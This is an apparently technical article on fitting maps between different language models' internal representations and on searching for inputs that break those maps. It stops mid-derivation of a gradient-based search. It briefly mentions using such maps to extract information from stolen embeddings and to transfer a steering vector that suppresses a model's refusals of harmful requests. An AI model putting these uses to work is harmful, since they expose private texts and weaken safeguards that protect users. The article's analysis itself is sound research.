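# Searching for inputs that break a fitted map between two models' representations, and refitting the map on them

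## What is a fitted map between two models' representations, and how good are current maps?

At each layer, a language model computes a vector of activations for every token of the prompt, and later layers use these vectors to predict the next token. The model's representation of an input is its activation vector at a chosen layer. Researchers usually take the vector at the last token, because only that position has access to the whole prompt.

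A fitted map is a function that takes one model's vector for a prompt and predicts another model's vector for the same prompt. Suppose the map goes from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, to Qwen2.5-7B, a larger one from Alibaba, and both process the question "Is it safe to eat raw potatoes?" Llama produces a vector of 2,048 numbers at each of its 16 layers, and Qwen produces one of 3,584 numbers at each of its 28. The seventh number in Llama's vector has no particular relation to the seventh in Qwen's, but the two vectors presumably encode much the same content, since both models can answer the question.

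In this example, Llama is the source model and Qwen is the target model. For an input x, f(x) is the source's representation and g(x) is the target's. The map T should take f(x) to a point close to g(x). The inputs used to fit T are called anchors. To fit T, one runs both models on each anchor, records f(x) and g(x), and chooses T so that T(f(x)) is close to g(x) on the anchors.

A small experiment shows why a simple T might be enough. In *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same network several times on images of handwritten digits, forcing it to compress each image to two numbers so that they could plot the results. The plots had different orientations but nearly the same distances between points. The data determined the shape, which was then oriented by chance factors such as the random starting weights.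 Models of different sizes and from different makers match less closely, and how much less has to be measured.

### What the maps are for

People want these maps mostly so that they can reuse tools built for one model on another. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a representation, such as whether the model is about to answer wrongly. Another is a steering vector, a direction added to a representation to change the model's behaviour, for example to make it refuse less often. New open models appear quickly, and *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) presents maps as a way to avoid rebuilding such tools for each one.

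The two tools travel in opposite directions. To use an old probe on a new model, one translates the new model's representation into the old model's coordinates and applies the probe there, so the new model is the source. If the map is T(v) = Mv + b and the probe scores a representation by its product with a vector w, then

wᵀ(M f(x) + b) = (Mᵀw)ᵀ f(x) + wᵀb,

and reading the new model directly with Mᵀw gives the same score up to a constant. A steering vector δ is a displacement, so the offset b cancels and δ becomes Mδ in the new model. Here the old model is the source. Transferring both tools therefore takes two maps, one each way.

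An attacker who steals a database of text embeddings (vectors that summarise whole passages) produced by an unknown model could use a fitted map to translate them into the space of a known model, then extract information about the texts.

### Ways of fitting a map

**Ridge regression** fits the affine map T(v) = Mv + b by minimising

Σᵢ ‖M f(xᵢ) + b − g(xᵢ)‖² + λ‖M‖²

over the anchors xᵢ. The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second penalises large coefficients. The solution has a closed form. Subtract the mean from each model's anchor representations, stack them as the columns of matrices F and G, and M = G Fᵀ(F Fᵀ + λI)⁻¹. The penalty matters because M is large. For the Llama and Qwen pair it has about 7.3 million coefficients, and with fewer than 2,048 anchors infinitely many matrices fit every anchor perfectly while disagreeing about other inputs.

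**Orthogonal Procrustes** allows only rotations and reflections (RᵀR = I) and minimises Σᵢ ‖R f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)‖². The singular value decomposition G Fᵀ = UΣVᵀ gives the solution, R = UVᵀ. The map preserves every distance and angle, so it suits two models whose representations differ only in orientation. When the dimensions differ, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) pads the shorter vectors with zeros.

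The restriction lowers accuracy surprisingly little. Maiorca trained linear classifiers on the outputs of pretrained encoders, then fed each classifier translated outputs from other encoders. Each map was fitted on roughly as many random anchors as the representations had dimensions. On CIFAR-100, an image benchmark with 100 classes, the classifiers averaged 76% on their own encoders. On translated outputs, they averaged 71% with Procrustes, 68% with an affine map trained by gradient descent and 62% with unpenalised least squares. On TREC, a set of questions to sort by type, the affine map did slightly better than Procrustes, with 82% against 79%. When anchors are scarce, a less restricted map is not reliably more accurate.

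**Relative representations**, the method of Moschella and colleagues, describe an input by its similarity to each of K anchors:

r(x) = (cos(f(x), f(a₁)), …, cos(f(x), f(a_K))).

Rotating or rescaling a model's space leaves these cosines unchanged, so two models that differ only in that way give the same r(x). Let A_f and A_g be the matrices whose rows are the anchors' representations in the source and the target, scaled to length one. Maiorca predicts the target representation by converting r(x) back into the target's coordinates as A_g⁺ r(x), where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a least-squares substitute for the inverse. For a source vector of length one, r(x) is A_f f(x), so the procedure is the linear map A_g⁺A_f.

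This inversion is unstable when anchors are similar to one another, because A_g then has singular values close to zero. The pseudo-inverse divides by them, which turns small differences between the two models' cosines into large errors. Maiorca drops near-duplicate anchors and averages several reconstructions. On TREC, a few anchors with a stable inverse gave the best results, so at least with this method, adding an anchor can worsen the results.

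**A trained stitching layer** is fitted to make the target model perform well on a task. Stitching means feeding a translated source representation into the target's later layers and running the target from there. Training chooses T to minimise Σᵢ ℓ(h(T(f(xᵢ))), yᵢ), where h is those later layers, yᵢ is the correct output and ℓ is the task's loss. Moschella and colleagues credit the idea to Lenc and Vedaldi (2015). The objective doesn't require T(f(x)) to resemble g(x), so a stitching layer can score well on its task and still be a poor translation.

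**A nonlinear network** can bend the space as well as rotate and stretch it. The current example is MATCHA, the method of Sudakov and colleagues, which translates all layers at once. Stack the source's layers as the rows of a matrix X. MATCHA first computes mixing weights

α(X) = softmax(Q K(X)ᵀ/√d),

where Q holds one learned query for each target layer, K(X) holds one key computed from each source layer, and d is the length of a key. It then forms Z = α(X) X W, with a single learned matrix W for all layers, and outputs Z + FF(Z), where FF is a small two-layer network. Training minimises the mean squared error on the anchors. Because α depends on the input, two prompts can draw on different source layers. Structure seems to matter more here than raw flexibility: a plain network on the flattened activations did substantially worse than any of the structured variants.

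**Unpaired translation** does without anchors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced vec2vec, which needs only a pile of embeddings from each model, computed on different texts. It trains a map F from source to target and a map B back again under several losses:

- An adversarial loss trains a second network to tell translated embeddings from real ones and rewards F for fooling it.
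- A cycle loss, ‖B(F(u)) − u‖², requires that a round trip return an embedding u to its starting point.
- A geometry loss keeps the dot products between embeddings the same after translation.
- A reconstruction loss requires that an embedding survive passage through the shared space in the middle of the network.

For one pair of models, leaving out either the cycle loss or the geometry loss reduced the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

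### How accurate current maps are

Sudakov and colleagues ran the widest recent comparison in October 2026. They fitted a map for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They drew the anchors from the 1,030 training conversations in LIMA, a collection of varied instructions, and held some conversations back for tuning. They tested the maps on LIMA's 300 held-out prompts. The table gives the range of averages over three groups of pairs, alongside those for Command-V, an earlier method that fits a linear regression between layers at the same relative depth.

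| Score | What it measures | MATCHA | Command-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 | Share of prompts whose true target representation is the nearest one to the translated representation | 0.81–0.85 | 0.54–0.63 |
| Precision@1 | Share of prompts whose translated representation is, among all translated ones, the nearest to the true target representation | 0.96–0.97 | 0.40–0.52 |
| Jaccard@5 | Overlap between a prompt's five nearest neighbours in the source space and its five nearest after translation (shared neighbours divided by all neighbours in either set) | 0.41–0.43 | 0.32–0.35 |
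| Token-Jaccard@5 | The same kind of overlap, measured on the target's next-token predictions | 0.42–0.46 | 0.28–0.32 |

A random guess would find the right prompt once in 300 tries, so these are strong results. They also leave plenty of room. A recall of 0.83 means that for about 50 of the 300 test prompts the translated vector lies closer to some other prompt's representation than to the right one. A Jaccard score of 0.43 corresponds to keeping three of five neighbours. Pairs that include Gemma scored consistently lower. When the team used the maps to carry over a probe for wrong answers to trivia questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69. (AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

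Sadeghi and Becker (November 2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how well probes and steering vectors work after being transferred from one model to another. They fitted ridge maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia, then transferred probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment, giving 12 combinations of model pair and concept. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. The transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 cases.

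The maps in that study were fitted without the concept texts as anchors, and they were less accurate on those texts. They explained 48–70% of the variance in the target's representations on held-out neutral text, but 13–47% on the truthfulness and sentiment texts. The probes still worked because a linear probe depends on only one direction, so the map can get the rest of the vector badly wrong without changing the probe's score. Successful probe transfer is therefore weak evidence that the map is accurate.

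Anchors often leave out the inputs that matter most. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call external tools, fits its linear map between models only on benign inputs, excluding harmful requests. Sudakov and colleagues fitted their maps on LIMA's general-purpose prompts, then used them to transfer a steering vector that suppresses refusals of harmful requests. This approach is sensible for testing whether a general map carries over to a special use, but a map's accuracy on inputs like its anchors is weak evidence of its accuracy on the inputs where people use it.

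The results for vec2vec show how large such a drop can be. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on Natural Questions, a set of search queries with answers from Wikipedia, and measured how often the translated embedding was closer to the correct embedding than to any other candidate. With 8,192 candidates from the same dataset, this share ranged from 82% to 100% across 20 ordered pairs of embedding models. On tweets, with only 800 candidates, it stayed at 80% or above for 19 of the pairs. On medical records, with 8,192 candidates, it fell below 15% for nine pairs.

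For one pair, GTR to E5, both widely used embedding models, the share of correct matches fell from 84% on Natural Questions to 1% on the medical records, and the average rank of the correct match worsened from about 3 to about 1,414. The average cosine similarity between translated and true embeddings barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82, so it would not have revealed the drop. A baseline that blends candidate embeddings reached a cosine of 0.93 on the same records while matching none of them, so a high cosine there mostly reflects how similar the records' embeddings are. That similarity also makes matching harder, which probably explains some of the fall in matches, rather than a worse map.

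Training was also unstable. With 15 random seeds and a fixed training budget, 14 runs reached 80% correct matches when the two embedding models shared an underlying architecture, but only 3 did when the architectures differed. The main reported results use the best of several starts. The instability appears to come more from adversarial training than from unpaired translation. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced the adversarial network with a linear method that clusters each model's embeddings, matches the clusters by their mutual similarities and then refines a Procrustes map. It reached 96–100% correct matches on every pair in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, with little variation between repeated runs. Those tests used only Natural Questions, so they don't bear on the medical-records result.

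### What a good average leaves untested

All of these scores are averages over a sample of ordinary inputs. Suppose a map works well except on 1 input in 10,000, where it fails completely. The chance that a random test set of 300 contains no such input is

(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97.

A test on 300 random inputs would miss a failure that occurs on 1 in 10,000 inputs about 97% of the time. A 95% chance of finding at least one failing input would require about 30,000 random inputs. A perfect score on 300 inputs shows, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A system that handles a million inputs a day would meet the 1-in-10,000 failure about 100 times a day.

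A larger test set is more likely to include this kind of failure, but the failure is still hard to notice in the average. Jha and colleagues evaluated on 65,536 texts, which would almost certainly include a few such failures, but six or seven of them would lower the average by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Random sampling also covers only the distribution being sampled, so it doesn't protect against a user who deliberately looks for bad inputs or a change in what the model is used for.

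The natural response is to search for the failures directly. This is unusually practical for maps between models, because checking an input takes no human judgement: anyone who can run both models can compute f(x) and g(x) and measure the disagreement between T(f(x)) and g(x), by whichever measure suits the purpose. The same computation yields a new anchor. That suggests a procedure in four steps:

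1. Fit the map T on the current anchors.
2. Search the allowed inputs for the one where T(f(x)) disagrees most with g(x).
3. Add that input to the anchors, with the pair of representations the two models produce for it.
4. Refit T on the enlarged set, and return to the search.

Each round refits the map using information about the worst known error. Repeated rounds may produce a reliable map, with only a small disagreement on every allowed input, or each refit may fix one failure and cause another elsewhere.

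## What counts as a failure of the map?

The search in step 2 maximises a measure of disagreement. Two reasonable measures can pick out quite different inputs as the worst, and refitting will then correct different errors in the map. The outcome also depends on which inputs the search may consider.

### Four measures of disagreement

**Squared distance**, ‖T(f(x)) − g(x)‖², is what ridge regression minimises on the anchors. It weights every coordinate of the target's representation equally, so one coordinate with large values can dominate the distance even if the target's later layers hardly use it.

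**Rescaled distance** divides the error in each coordinate by that coordinate's normal variation:

Σⱼ (T(f(x))ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ)² / σⱼ²,

where σⱼ² is the variance of the target's j-th coordinate over ordinary inputs. A common summary, R², uses the total instead: it equals one minus the map's total squared error divided by the target's total variance. A perfect map has an R² of 1, and always predicting the mean gives 0. This makes different target models comparable, but it divides every input's error by the same number, so it can't change which input is the worst. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, divide by the length of g(x) instead. That does change the ranking, because an error of a given size then counts for more when the target's representation is short.

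Under **nearest-neighbour retrieval**, the map fails on x when T(f(x)) lies closer to some other input's representation than to g(x). Whether x counts as a failure therefore depends on which other inputs are in the candidate set. A search that maximises retrieval failures will tend to return near-duplicates, such as two prompts that differ by a comma, and confusing those is harmless for most purposes.

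**KL divergence** (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares behaviour. Running the target's later layers from g(x) gives its normal probabilities p for the next token, and running them from T(f(x)) gives probabilities q. Then

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

Each term compares the two probabilities of one token on a log scale, weighted by the token's normal probability. The sum is zero only when p and q are identical. If the target normally gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10%, but gives each 50% with the translated representation, the divergence is 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping p and q gives 0.51, so the order matters. With the normal output first, the divergence becomes very large when a token that is normally likely gets a probability near zero with the translated representation.

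Pinsker's inequality helps in choosing a threshold. It bounds the difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to any event by √(KL/2), so a KL divergence below 0.02 guarantees that translation changes no probability by more than 0.1.

### An example in which the scores disagree

Suppose the target's representation has two coordinates, and its later layers compute

0.01 × (first coordinate) + 4 × (second coordinate).

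Suppose this output is the log-odds of answering "yes" instead of "no", and is normally 0, so the two answers are equally likely. The map's error is (1, 0) on one input and (0, 0.5) on another. The two coordinates have standard deviations of 4 and 0.5, and each input has one rival candidate, whose representation differs from the correct one by (1.5, 0).

| Score | Error (1, 0) | Error (0, 0.5) | Worse error |
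|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 1 | 0.25 | (1, 0) |
| Rescaled distance | 0.06 | 1 | (0, 0.5) |
| Retrieval | wrong input | right input | (1, 0) |
| Change in log-odds | 0.01 | 2 | (0, 0.5) |
| KL divergence | 0.00001 | 0.43 | (0, 0.5) |

A search by distance would return the first input, whose error barely changes the answer, and miss the second, whose error moves the probability of "yes" from 50% to 88%.

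Rescaling gave the same ranking as behaviour only because of the standard deviations chosen. If they were swapped, rescaling would rank the first error as worse. How much a coordinate varies is an unreliable guide to how much the later layers depend on it. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, found this in a small image classifier. Among maps restricted to a few dimensions, those chosen to reproduce the most variance preserved accuracy less well than those trained on the task.

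KL divergence can also miss large changes in log-odds or log-probability. If the target were confident, with log-odds of 8, the error (0, 0.5) would again change the log-odds by 2, but the divergence would be only 0.0004. If translation cuts a token's probability from one in a million to one in a billion, the token's log-probability changes by almost 7, but the token adds only about 0.000007 to the divergence.

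*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models' output distributions can be arbitrarily close even when no linear map relates their representations. The proof concerns models in which each token has an output vector, and a token's score is the product of that vector with the final representation. It constructs a second model by shuffling the output vectors among the tokens and moving each representation so that it keeps its angle to the vector of its most likely token. As the output vectors grow longer, both models become almost certain of the same token, so the divergence between their output distributions shrinks towards zero.

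*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter score, the distance between the two sets of logits (the token scores before conversion to probabilities). A small logit distance implies nearly linearly related representations. A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance only up to a factor of 4(log τ)²/τ, where τ is the smallest probability either model gives any token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ is at most 0.00001 and the factor is at least 50 million, so the guarantee from KL divergence is useless in practice.

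In an experiment on bird images, they trained "student" classifiers to imitate a "teacher". A linear classifier could read an attribute, such as crest colour, from the teacher's representations with 92% accuracy. Students trained to minimise KL divergence named the bird's class correctly 93% of the time, but a linear classifier could read the attribute from their representations with only 6% accuracy, compared with 3% for guessing. For students trained on logit distance, the attribute could be read with 72–75% accuracy.

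These students learned their own output layers, whereas a translated representation goes into the target's existing ones, so there is less room for such a loss. KL divergence is still insensitive to unlikely tokens, though. It suits a map used to run the target, but if the map is used to transfer a probe with direction w, the relevant error is |wᵀ(T(f(x)) − g(x))|, which can be large even when the divergence is small.

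### Why good behaviour can mislead

The blind spot gets worse when the map has been trained on behaviour, because training can then exploit it. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) stitched small image classifiers together at every pair of layers. The stitched networks were accurate even when the source layer came much later in its network than the target layer did in its own. They suspected that the stitch was "hacking" the target by feeding it something unlike its normal representation that still produced the right answer. They checked this by comparing squared errors, but the result was inconclusive.

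In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) gave better evidence by comparing two ways of fitting the same affine map. Task-loss matching trains the map as a stitching layer, as described earlier, here using the correct labels. Direct matching ignores the labels and minimises the average distance between T(f(x)) and g(x).

They applied direct matching and task-loss matching to two kinds of image classifier, ResNets and vision transformers. They began with an easy test of whether each layer in a network came out as most similar to itself. Direct matching passed every time, while task-loss matching passed 64% of the time for ResNets and 24% for transformers. They then trained detectors to tell the target's genuine representations from abnormal ones. In most cases the detectors completely separated the output of task-loss matching from genuine representations,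 even though the stitched networks were mostly very accurate. When direct matching gave an accurate stitched network, its output looked genuine.

Csiszárik and colleagues had already shown that accuracy leaves a map a great deal of freedom. They stitched a trained network to itself, starting from the identity map, which is a perfect translation. They then trained the stitch to keep the network's accuracy while lowering its CKA (centred kernel alignment). CKA compares how similar each pair of inputs is in one representation with how similar the same pair is in the other. For centred representations stacked as the rows of X and Y, it is

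CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

and it equals 1 when the two differ only by rotation and scale. CKA fell from 1 to below 0.7 while accuracy stayed essentially the same. For comparison, stitches between separately trained ResNets averaged 0.92. The training deliberately looked for a distorted map, so the result shows that accuracy permits such maps, not that ordinary training produces ones this distorted.

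In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (ICML 2025), Smith, Mannering and Marcu tested stitching without a source network. For each class, they drew a random vector and used many noisy copies of it in place of a source's representations of that class. They then trained a stitch from these clusters into a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. When they stitched at the third residual block (a group of layers) or later, the network gave the assigned class 97–100% of the time, compared with its normal accuracy of 76% on photographs. At the first two blocks, accuracy was below 5%.

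The noise contained no information about photographs, but it was well clustered, so the stitch only had to send each cluster somewhere the target would classify as required. In another test, Smith and colleagues split a digit classifier and rejoined it with a stitch trained on labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 had to come out as an 8. This also worked, especially at later layers.

These results show that label accuracy is not reliable evidence of good translation, but they are weaker evidence against using a comparison with the target's own output on the same input. That comparison would have revealed the shifted digits, since the classifier normally labels a 7 as a 7. It wasn't possible for the noise clusters because there was no shared input.

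Even agreement with the target's output can mislead when it is measured on ordinary inputs. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a source model on images in which a coloured pixel revealed the class, and a target model on the same kind of images without the pixel. The source relied on the pixel and did little better than chance when it was missing. On images with the pixel, stitched networks agreed closely with the target at deep layers, whether the stitch had been fitted to labels, to the target's outputs or directly to its representations. They agreed because the pixel always matched the object. An image of a cat with the pixel for "dog" should break the agreement. A search for disagreement could find such an image, but an average over images with matching pixels could not reveal the failure.

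Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested how well behaviour identifies the representation behind it. They used one of 20 vision models at a time to simulate human judgements of which of three images is the odd one out, then fitted a linear map from every model to the simulated answers. Even with millions of trials, the model that had generated the answers was the best predictor of them less than 80% of the time. They added enough randomness to the answers to match human inconsistency, so the problem should be milder between two deterministic models.

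It is therefore sensible to fit the map on distances, search with the score that suits the map's use, and record both distance and behaviour for every input found.

### Which inputs are allowed?

Let 𝒳 be the set of allowed inputs and d the chosen measure of disagreement. The worst-case error is

E(T, 𝒳) = max over x in 𝒳 of d(T(f(x)), g(x)).

Adding inputs to 𝒳 can only raise this number or leave it unchanged, so a worst-case error means little unless 𝒳 is stated.

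If 𝒳 is unrestricted, it contains every string of tokens or every grid of pixels, and nearly all of those are noise. The target still computes a representation for noise, but nothing in its training made that representation meaningful. Using such an input as an anchor forces the map to fit an arbitrary vector, possibly making it fit worse on inputs that matter.

Athanasiadis and colleagues provide some evidence of this drawback. Starting from random pixels, they adjusted each image until the source model represented it almost exactly as it represented a real photograph. They fitted stitches on these synthetic images and tested them on ordinary ones. Agreement with the target fell to chance for the source that relied on coloured pixels, and fell less for two networks that differed only in their starting weights. They attribute the drop to a real difference in what the two models ignore, which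 is plausible. For someone who only wants to translate photographs, the drop also suggests that fitting on unnatural anchors can make the map worse.

The simplest way to limit the search is to use a **natural collection**, such as a million real prompts. One can check every item, so the maximum error is exact, and the target's representations are as meaningful as they ever are. The result doesn't cover inputs outside the collection. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted linear maps for 20 pairs of language models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On arithmetic word problems, the same maps had an average R² of −3.83, meaning their squared error was almost five times the target's variance.

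For images, the search is usually limited to **small perturbations** of a real input, in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. The picture looks the same to a person, so a large new disagreement is clearly a fault in the map. Text has no close equivalent, because the smallest edit replaces a whole token and can reverse the meaning, as when "safe" becomes "unsafe". This limit also restricts the search to inputs near the chosen starting inputs.

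A search can also use the **outputs of a generator**, a separate model that turns a code or an instruction into an input. By varying the code, the search can find realistic inputs that no collection contains. It can't find kinds of input that the generator doesn't produce, and extreme codes can yield malformed results.

**Fluent text** is broader still and includes any string with a high enough average log-probability per token under a reference language model. But fluency is an imperfect measure of realism. Repetitive text scores well, while misspelt questions and clinical shorthand, which real users type, may score badly.

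The right choice of 𝒳 depends on how people will use the map. For translating a company's archive, the archive itself is a good choice. If the map supports a probe that screens requests from the public, 𝒳 should also include noise, because an attacker can send it.

### Disagreement is not the same as error

The target supplies the reference value g(x), even when the target is wrong about the world. Suppose it normally answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. A faithful map leads it to answer "Sydney" again. If the translated representation produces "Canberra", the map has failed even though the answer is now correct. The map has not failed if the source and target both represent the answer as Sydney and the map preserves this shared error.

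Whether a score measures error or disagreement depends on what the prediction is compared with. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) measures error, scoring stitched language models by how well they predict the next token of real text, and finds them close to the original models. The KL divergence from the target's normal prediction would measure disagreement instead.

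Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitches both on true labels and on the target's outputs, and found the results highly correlated. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that the two kinds of stitch can behave differently, particularly on their synthetic images. These findings are compatible because when the target is usually right, its outputs mostly match the labels. The outputs and labels differ where the target is wrong, and a search that scores the map against labels will favor those inputs.

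Armstrong and colleagues took questions that the source model answered correctly and the target answered wrongly, inserted the translated source representation into the target, and counted how often the answer became correct. This correction rate is a different measure from translation accuracy, though the two are easy to confuse. On TruthfulQA, it ranged from 14% to 50% across the model pairs, using the best of 128 settings for each. It had almost no correlation with the map's R² (about −0.07).

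This is less surprising than it looks, because a perfect map would return the target's own representation at the position where it was fitted, which would not help correct the target's wrong answer. The correction rate rises when the map's output departs from g(x) in a useful way. Likewise, when a stitched network is more accurate than the target on the same inputs, as happened in several of Smith and colleagues' experiments, the stitch must be doing something other than translating.

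The two quantities can still be combined. A stitched model's answer can be wrong only if the target's normal answer is wrong or the two answers differ, so

share wrong after translation ≤ share the target gets wrong + share of answers that differ.

Better anchors can reduce only the last term. Reducing the target's own errors requires a better target.

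## How are the failing inputs found?

To find failing inputs, one can score the inputs in an existing collection or construct new ones by optimisation. Construction can find failures that no collection contains, but it may miss the worst one, and it often produces inputs that no user would type or photograph.

### Scoring a collection

Searching a collection means running both models on every input, computing the disagreement, and keeping the inputs where it is largest. This needs no gradients and works with any measure of disagreement. A million prompts require a million forward passes through each model.

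A close analogue is the search by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They tested circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that researchers believe perform a particular task. To run a circuit alone, they replaced the contribution of every other component with its contribution on a different, "corrupted" input. They then measured the KL divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's. Like a map between two models, a circuit is an approximation that one can check against the real model on any input.

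They took three circuits from earlier research on small language models, each for a task with a fixed template:

- **Names:** complete a sentence such as "Sean gave a basketball to" with the name of the other person mentioned.
- **Parameters:** name the next parameter that the description of a Python function should cover.
- **Years:** complete the end date of an event with a year later than its start.

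For each task, they combined 1,000 ordinary inputs with 1,000 corrupted ones, giving one million pairs.

| Task | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Parameters | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The means are high partly because the corrupted inputs could differ from the ordinary ones in every detail of the template. When the team matched the two more closely, the mean for the names task fell to 0.59, but the worst pair was still about 15 standard deviations above that mean. With the closer matching, the circuit did much better on average but still failed badly on some harmless-looking sentences.

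A large divergence did not always mean a wrong answer. On the years task, the circuit's most likely completion matched the full model's for all ten of the worst pairs. The divergence was high because a start date such as 1694 leaves few valid end dates, while the corrupted inputs, with start dates such as 1601, allow almost any.

The worst inputs can also suggest why an approximation fails. Seven of the ten worst pairs on the parameters task shared one corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to answer "file" even when the ordinary input contained no such parameter. On the names task, the team suspected that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, but the other four, including the worst, involve a basketball. Ten inputs can't confirm the team's suspicion, but the team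 also cites further evidence for it.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a way to avoid reading too much into such a list. The method compares two models' responses to the same prompts, which are split into two sets. A language model looks at about 20 pairs of responses from the first set and proposes a difference in plain words. A statistical test on the second set then checks whether the difference is real. The same split would work for a list of mapping failures. A researcher could propose "the map fails on medical abbreviations" from one half of the collection and test it on the other.

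### What a random sample can rule out

If a collection is too large to score in full, one can score a random sample and ask how bad the rest could be. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a result that partly answers this. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (p + ε)n rounded up. The probability that this score is at least as high as the true p-th percentile is

P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ k − 1).

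For the 99th percentile (p = 0.99) and a margin ε of 0.005, 1,049 independent samples give 95% confidence. k is then 1,044, so the bound is the sixth-largest score in the sample. On average, about 10.5 of the sampled inputs will come from the worst 1% of the distribution. The bound is too low only if fewer than six do, which has a probability of about 5%. With only 299 samples, the largest score would be a valid bound, but usually a looser one.

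The samples must be independent, but the million circuit pairs are not, because each ordinary input appears in 1,000 of them. The team suggests cautiously counting them as 1,000 samples, which gives 93% confidence at the same margin.

A percentile bound limits how many inputs exceed a value but not how far they exceed it, so it doesn't bound the maximum. For example, one map might have an error of 1 on every input, while another has an error of 1 on all but 1 input in 10,000, where its error is 1,000. Both have the same 99th percentile, and a sample of 1,049 inputs would usually miss the bad ones. A larger sample can bound a higher percentile, but some fraction of inputs always remains above it. Bounding the maximum requires either scoring every allowed input or proving a limit on how quickly the disagreement can change from one input to the next.

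### Which inputs to score first

Scoring takes less compute if one can guess where the failures are. Two recent studies suggest this is possible, because models tend to disagree about the same inputs.

To compare many models at once, Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, rotated each model's representations towards a shared average, recomputed the average, and repeated the two steps until the average settled. They then gave each new input a consistency score, the mean cosine similarity between its aligned representations over all pairs of models:

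S(x) = mean over i ≠ j of cos(Rᵢ fᵢ(x), Rⱼ fⱼ(x)),

where fᵢ(x) is model i's representation and Rᵢ its rotation.

Scores from one group of vision models correlated strongly with scores from very different groups. Transformers differed from one another on the same images as convolutional networks did, and the same was true of models trained with and without labels. The images with the lowest scores tended to be cluttered, ambiguous or atypical. Groups of untrained networks gave largely unrelated scores, so the pattern must come mostly from what models learn. Correlations between groups of language models with different architectures were only moderate.

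The inputs that broke an earlier map are therefore good first candidates for testing a map between two new models. They can't replace a full search, because Saha and colleagues allowed only rotations, and a high correlation across all images doesn't guarantee that two pairs of models share the few worst images.

In September 2026, Ma, Han and colleagues, in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, predicted disagreement between models from a single model's representation. They defined agreement as the share of an image's 50 nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its 50 nearest in another, averaged over the other models. They trained a small network to predict this number from the first model's representation. Predicted and measured agreement had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.75 when each of three widely used image encoders served as the first model. A representation from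 the encoder CLIP also helped predict the agreement among three other models, with a correlation of 0.58.

Predicting agreement took 5.34 milliseconds per image, while measuring it with a fast neighbour search took 20.54. For a map between two models, avoiding runs of the target model would save more compute. Qwen2.5-7B has about six times as many parameters as Llama-3.2-1B, so it takes roughly six times as much compute to run. Running Llama on ten million prompts, and Qwen only on the 5% with the lowest predicted agreement, would take about a fifth as much compute as running both models on all of them.

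A search that relies on such a predictor can miss failures for two reasons. First, the predictor is less reliable on unusual inputs. The correlation fell to between 0.41 and 0.66 on nine other image datasets, and to 0.39 under the heaviest noise. Second, the predictor can't detect differences that the source doesn't represent. If f(x) is the same for two inputs, both get the same score, even when the map is accurate for one and badly wrong for the other. It is therefore worth running the target on a random sample of the inputs that the predictor rates as safe.

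### Constructing inputs by gradient ascent

If x is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, one can start from some input and repeatedly change it in the direction that increases the disagreement fastest. The error is r(x) = T(f(x)) − g(x), where f is the source, T is the map and g is the target, and the squared disagreement is D(x) = ‖r(x)‖². J_f, J_T and J_g are the Jacobians (matrices of partial derivatives) of f, T and g.

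If the input changes by a small amount Δ, the source's representation changes by about J_f Δ, so the translation changes by J_T J_f Δ. Meanwhile the target's own representation changes by J_g Δ. The error therefore becomes

r(x + Δ) ≈ r(x) + (J_T J_f − J_g) Δ,

and the squared disagreement becomes

D(x + Δ) ≈ D(x) + 2 r(x)ᵀ (J_T J_f − J_g) Δ.

The gradient is the vector that multiplies Δ:

∇D(x) = 2 (J_T J_f − J_g)ᵀ r(x).

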